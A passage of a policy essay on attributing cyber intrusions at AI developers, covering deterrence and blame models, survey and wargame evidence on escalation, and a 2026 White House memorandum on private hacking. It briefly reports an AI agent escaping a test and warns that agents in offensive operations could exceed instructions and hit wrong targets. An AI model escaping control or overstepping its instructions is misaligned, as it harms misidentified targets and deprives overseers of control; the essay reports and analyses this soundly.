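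Baliga and colleagues also argue that an impostor should prefer to imitate a suspect that is already aggressive, whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, and whose methods are easy to copy. Chinese hackers seem to fit at least the first two conditions. The paper suggests that the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for intrusions traced to China partly because it worries about impostors.

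### When better information weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in attribution, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose culprits are clear, lead to fewer attacks on the defender.

In one of their examples, better evidence backfires. North Korea is the only potential attacker, and the United States retaliates if it is at least 50 per cent sure that an attack took place. Its detection system raises an alarm after three quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack.

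American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea is responsible. When an alarm goes off and they don't find it, they become less suspicious, because a real attack might have contained it. If North Korea behaved as before, the probability of an attack after such an alarm would drop from 50 to 40 per cent, and the United States would not retaliate. North Korea can exploit this, and ends up attacking at a third of its opportunities.

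In another example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who was responsible. At first it fails to detect a third of Israel's attacks. Each attack it detects looks either "Israeli" or "Saudi". Attacks that look "Saudi" always come from Saudi Arabia, and those that look "Israeli" come from Israel 76 per cent of the time. Iran is therefore sure enough to retaliate in both cases, so Israel attacks at only 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent.

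Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38 per cent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for these attacks and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of the additional Saudi attacks look Israeli, which reduces Iran's confidence that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating for attacks that look Israeli too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

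A developer that installs better intrusion detection could cause the same problem for its government if the system finds many more intruders whom nobody can identify. But the finding concerns only deterrence, and the developer still needs to find intruders to remove them. The result also depends on attackers knowing roughly what the defender can detect. If they don't know, or don't adjust, more information can only help the defender.

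Baliga and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which evidence will justify retaliation. In their example, the defender receives either a moderate or a strong signal. Without a commitment, it retaliates half the time after either. The best commitment is to retaliate three quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a moderate one, and the attacker then attacks only when it has a lot to gain. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three researchers, advises the United States to retaliate aggressively in clear cases and hold back in unclear ones. This advice would rule out retaliation for most footholds an AI developer is likely to find.

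The model leaves out one of the main dangers, that the accused state may retaliate. It uses a fixed number for the harm of punishing an innocent suspect, so it can't represent escalation to war. It also doesn't distinguish a spy from a saboteur.

### When it makes sense to blame someone

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of when a victim should blame an attacker. In the model, blame can be anything from public exposure to a counterattack. It hurts only a vulnerable attacker, such as one with networks the victim can attack or a reputation it wants to protect. Blaming an attacker that is not vulnerable makes the victim look weak or invites another attack.

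The victim gains g if it blames a vulnerable attacker and pays C if it blames one that is not vulnerable. If it stays silent it pays n, for example in public criticism. A victim that isn't sure which kind of attacker it faces should assign blame if its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) ÷ (g + C)

This looks much like the threshold rule, with C − n as the loss from acting wrongly and g + n as the loss from failing to act. But it uses the probability that blame would hurt the attacker, not the probability of guilt, so a government could be certain who broke in and still do better to say nothing.

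The formula also shows how public anger can change a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 4, g is 1 and n is 0 because nobody criticises the victim for its silence. The victim then needs to be 80 per cent sure that blame will hurt. If the public learns of the intrusion and n rises to 2, the threshold falls to 40 per cent, even though the victim has learned nothing new about the attacker.

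A victim may also be "knowledgeable", meaning that it can tell whether its attacker is vulnerable to blame. It should always blame a vulnerable attacker, but should blame one that is not vulnerable only if staying silent would do the victim more harm than blaming. An attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks. A vulnerable attacker that is sure to be blamed will attack only if it would gain more from the attack than it would lose from the blame. Even if the victim seems too unsure to assign blame, a vulnerable attacker has to consider the chance that the victim knows more than it seems to. For example, if the attacker would gain 2 from attacking and lose 5 from being blamed, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the victim is knowledgeable.

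Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility under construction. Syria probably knew who had done it, but had no good way to respond. A government might be in the same position after model weights are stolen from one of its AI developers, especially if the thief has no comparable model to steal in return. Its silence would not mean it didn't know who the thief was.

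The model also suggests that it is dangerous for one state to be much worse than another at identifying its attackers. The weaker state is likely to become a victim and may decide to attack first, because it has little to lose. If two AI powers both improved their attribution, each would have less reason to attack first. However, Baliga and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on the type of improvement.

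Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers would find it hard to put reasonable values on any of the model's quantities. They intend the model to show which questions to ask.

### A third party that wants two rivals to fight

In this model, an outsider can break the peace between two states by attacking one of them. This happens if the victim wrongly believes that its rival attacked and finds it worthwhile to assign blame, which gives the rival a reason to attack in turn. Edwards and colleagues point out that an accident can do the same. An AI agent that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could cause such an accident.

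A state whose AI projects are well behind those of the two leading countries might try to provoke a conflict between them, since it would benefit if they damaged each other. It could break into a developer in one country, leave code marks that point to the other, and install something that corrupts training. More ambitiously, it could do this to both countries in the same week. Each government would then be investigating an apparent attack by the other while hearing the other deny it.

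If the victim's government will act on a suspicion of 9 per cent, the provocateur's forgery would not have to be very good. The ambiguous foothold in the earlier example already raised suspicion to 11 per cent. A government with such a low threshold is easy to manipulate, particularly if its officials have said publicly how much they fear losing the AI race.

A government that understands this should assume that forgery is more common, which makes each trace weaker evidence. In the worked example, 10 per cent of other intruders forged the rival's code mark. If 30 per cent do, the mark appears in about 31 per cent of intrusions by others instead of 12 per cent, and the probability that the rival broke in falls from 56 to 32 per cent. If the chance that a rival who broke in was preparing sabotage is still 20 per cent, the probability that the rival was preparing sabotage falls to about 6 per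 cent, below the threshold again.

Baliga and colleagues suggest, without modelling it, that misattribution might sometimes stop a conflict from escalating globally. If a victim secretly retaliates against an innocent state, that state may not work out who attacked it and so may not respond. This would not work if the victim had already publicly accused the innocent state.

None of the intrusions at AI developers described so far is known to have been an attempt to provoke a conflict. Anyone who tried this would also take a considerable risk, because two powerful states might discover the deception and respond together.

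### How often cyber operations escalate

So far, states have rarely responded to cyber operations with greater force. *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023) examined several years of data on incidents between rival states, along with case studies of the United States' relations with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It found little support for the idea that espionage campaigns cause escalation. The United States was more willing to use its cyber capabilities against Iran and North Korea than against China and Russia, but the study classifies none of that activity as escalatory.

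The public also seems less inclined to use force after a cyberattack. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment, described in Good Authority, in which almost 1,100 Americans read about a hypothetical attack on US infrastructure. The type of attack and the amount of harm varied between respondents. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported airstrikes in response if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear.

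It is not clear why. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills so many, or may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker. A later study, *Responding to Uncertainty*, notes that cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects, so a lack of fear is probably not the whole explanation. Even so, 42 per cent is a lot of support for airstrikes. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans support answering a cyberattack in kind, which for an attack on an AI project could mean sabotaging the other side's project.

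In another survey, 800 people responded to a crisis scenario that researchers had also used in a wargame. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred to escalate with offensive cyber operations, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). In the wargame, players playing Beijing tended to wait, collect intelligence and use diplomacy.

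The most relevant wargame is in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), because it involves access to systems on which a state's survival might depend. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally powerful neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Some had a way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, some learned that the neighbour could disable theirs, some were in both positions and some in neither.

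No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, in which the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike, 9 per cent of teams did, and all of them had access to the neighbour's system. The share was 21 per cent among teams with this access and no vulnerability in their own system, and 11 per cent among teams with both. Fear about their own vulnerability did not lead teams to strike. Many players in the group with only a vulnerability said it had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, including 60 per cent in the first scenario.

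Discovering a rival's foothold may be less dangerous than having one in the rival's systems, because a government that can secretly disable its rival's AI projects might take risks it would otherwise avoid. But the caution of vulnerable teams in wargames also led some of them to give junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the decision. A government worried about losing its AI systems might similarly let software retaliate, with nobody checking whether it had identified the right culprit.

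The game did not test misattribution. Players learned from their own intelligence service which state had the access, and the game treated that information as correct.

### Whether this restraint would extend to AI projects

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that scholars have explained the lack of escalation by pointing out that most cyberattacks are not destructive enough to make a crisis worse. The same is true of much of what an intruder could do to an AI developer. Nobody dies when a training run fails, and a developer with good backups can resume it. If officials see it that way, they will probably respond much as they have to other intrusions.

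The explanation no longer works if they believe that losing a training run could make them lose the race. In terms of the threshold rule, M was modest in most of the historical cases. Few governments have believed M was enormous, so the historical evidence cannot show how they behave when they do.

A tense relationship may also change the result. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations relieve pressure in relatively peaceful times, when states use them instead of force, but can start a conflict when relations are already tense. A review of past cases could therefore mislead in a crisis over Taiwan even if it is right about an ordinary year. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* similarly says that nobody has seen cyber operations during a military crisis between two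 equally powerful nuclear states. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), writing about such a crisis between the United States and China, conclude that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed".

Some researchers also claim that cyber operations can calm a crisis. A critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses calls such claims extrapolations because the studies behind them were not designed to test this.

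There is a reasonable case for using the existing evidence anyway. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a discussion of cyber and nuclear risks, one speaker says that people have relied too much on comparisons with Pearl Harbor and 9/11, and would rather apply what researchers know about ordinary cyber operations to nuclear weapons, where there is very little data. The same argument applies to AI projects. The record of ordinary cyber operations is good reason to doubt that one foothold would start a war between states on normal terms, though it is much less reassuring about two states that each think the other is months from a decisive lead.

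### Whom an American company may hack

On 12 August 2026, US President Donald Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum with an explicit rule for uncertain attributions. It sets up a programme in which approved American companies may spy on or disrupt foreign cybercriminal groups under government supervision. The targets must not belong to a foreign government or be "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume a group meets this condition "unless clear intelligence exists" to the contrary.

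So the presumption errs on the side of treating state hackers as criminals. If intelligence agencies think there is a 70 per cent chance that a government runs a group, but have no clear intelligence, the group still counts as criminal. The memorandum does not define "clear". WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026) points out that the necessary intelligence is often hard to collect.

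The word "wholly" also matters. A gang that takes some orders from a ministry but chooses its other victims itself is not wholly under the government's direction. It could qualify as a target even if the evidence linking it to the ministry were excellent, so many proxies would count as criminals.

The presumption may reduce the risk of a state wrongly blaming its rival, but it applies only to the memorandum, so officials can still accuse a rival in another setting. It also makes action easier because, as Steptoe's *Cyber Offensive* notes, it could increase the number of potential targets. Alston & Bird, another law firm, warns that a company could unintentionally attack a state's hackers.

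The memorandum allows companies in the programme to propose operations based on threat information from other businesses, which could include an AI developer. Suppose a developer finds an intruder, and a security company gets approval to disable the intruder's servers. If the servers belong to a foreign intelligence service, that service may correctly conclude that it was attacked under US government supervision. American officials would think they had acted against a gang, while the other government would have good evidence that a state had attacked it. The security company would also have a commercial reason not to look too hard for a state connection, because finding one would end the job.

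The memorandum includes safeguards. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must coordinate on each operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The procedures must include checks with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies, which may know that a "gang" is really a foreign service. These rules should prevent the worst outcomes but would still allow a company to wipe or spy on a foreign service's servers.

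Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* adds that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. If an agent goes beyond its instructions, it could damage the wrong target before anyone notices. The article recommends limiting AI systems in the programme to a narrower set of targets, monitoring them in real time, and having a way to shut them down.

According to Baliga and colleagues, Clarke and Knake proposed the opposite presumption in 2010, arguing that governments should be responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, whether or not they had approved it. This might encourage governments to control their gangs. But a server's location is poor evidence of who used it, so the policy would also punish states whose computers someone else had hijacked. Both presumptions let officials avoid estimating how likely it is that a state was responsible, but they need that estimate to choose a sensible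 response.

### From preserving logs to retaliation

A government can do a good deal before it knows who the culprit is. The table starts with the responses that are easiest to undo.

| Response | What cannot be undone | The risk if the attribution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Nothing | None, and the logs may later clear the suspect |
| Expel the intruder | The intruder learns that someone has noticed | The developer locks out a contractor or employee for a while |
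| Search for matches at other firms | News of the intrusion may spread | Several firms repeat the same mistake |
| Ask the accused state privately | The accused learns some of what investigators know | Some ill will, though an innocent state may help |
| Accuse it publicly | Many people will remember the accusation and miss the retraction | Relations suffer and the real intruder escapes attention |
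| Impose sanctions | Lost business and broken contracts | Innocent companies pay, and the accused may impose sanctions too |
| Retaliate | The damage, and any response to it | An innocent state has a real reason to attack |

For the first two responses, F is close to zero, so even a slight suspicion justifies them. They also don't require knowing the culprit, because the developer needs to close a stolen account no matter who was using it. It should copy the logs first, since cleaning an infected machine can destroy evidence. It may also watch the intruder for a while, as investigators did in the Solar Sunrise case, but this is hard to justify if the intruder can alter a model in training.

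Other firms can search their records for the same credentials, servers and accounts. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed this kind of comparison to establish what had happened in July 2026. Firms should exchange these indicators without naming the suspect, because a firm that knows a government suspects China may treat every weak match as evidence for that theory.

A private question gives the accused state a chance to investigate without losing face. It works best if it includes something the state can check, such as a server name and a time. "Did you attack us?" will get a denial from nearly everyone, including a government whose own developer has lost control of an AI agent without realising it. A guilty state will learn from the question which of its tools to replace, so investigators need to choose a detail they can safely reveal.

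A public accusation is harder to take back, and it can also make punishment more likely. Edwards and colleagues argue that a victim who blames someone and then does nothing looks weak. A government that accuses someone to satisfy its critics may therefore soon face demands for punishment, based on evidence it had thought good enough only for a statement.

A government can lift mistaken sanctions in a day, but it may not want to admit the mistake, and the sanctioned companies may already have lost their customers. Sanctioning one company for a theft it demonstrably profited from is easier to defend than sanctioning a country's whole AI industry, because the justification doesn't depend on who ordered the theft.

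Retaliation could range from disrupting the rival's servers to sabotaging its AI projects or using military force. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, which Baliga and colleagues describe as apparently the first direct military response to a cyber threat. A government that retaliated on an 11 per cent suspicion of sabotage would be wrong about the sabotage roughly eight times in nine. In the example this figure comes from, there was a 44 per cent chance that the rival had not broken in at all.

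When the evidence is weak, a smaller retaliation has the advantage of doing less harm if it hits the wrong state. But Baliga and colleagues point out that a defender with a milder weapon may use it instead of a stronger one, and attackers who expect this have less to fear. A milder weapon also makes it tempting to retaliate when the government would otherwise have waited for better evidence.
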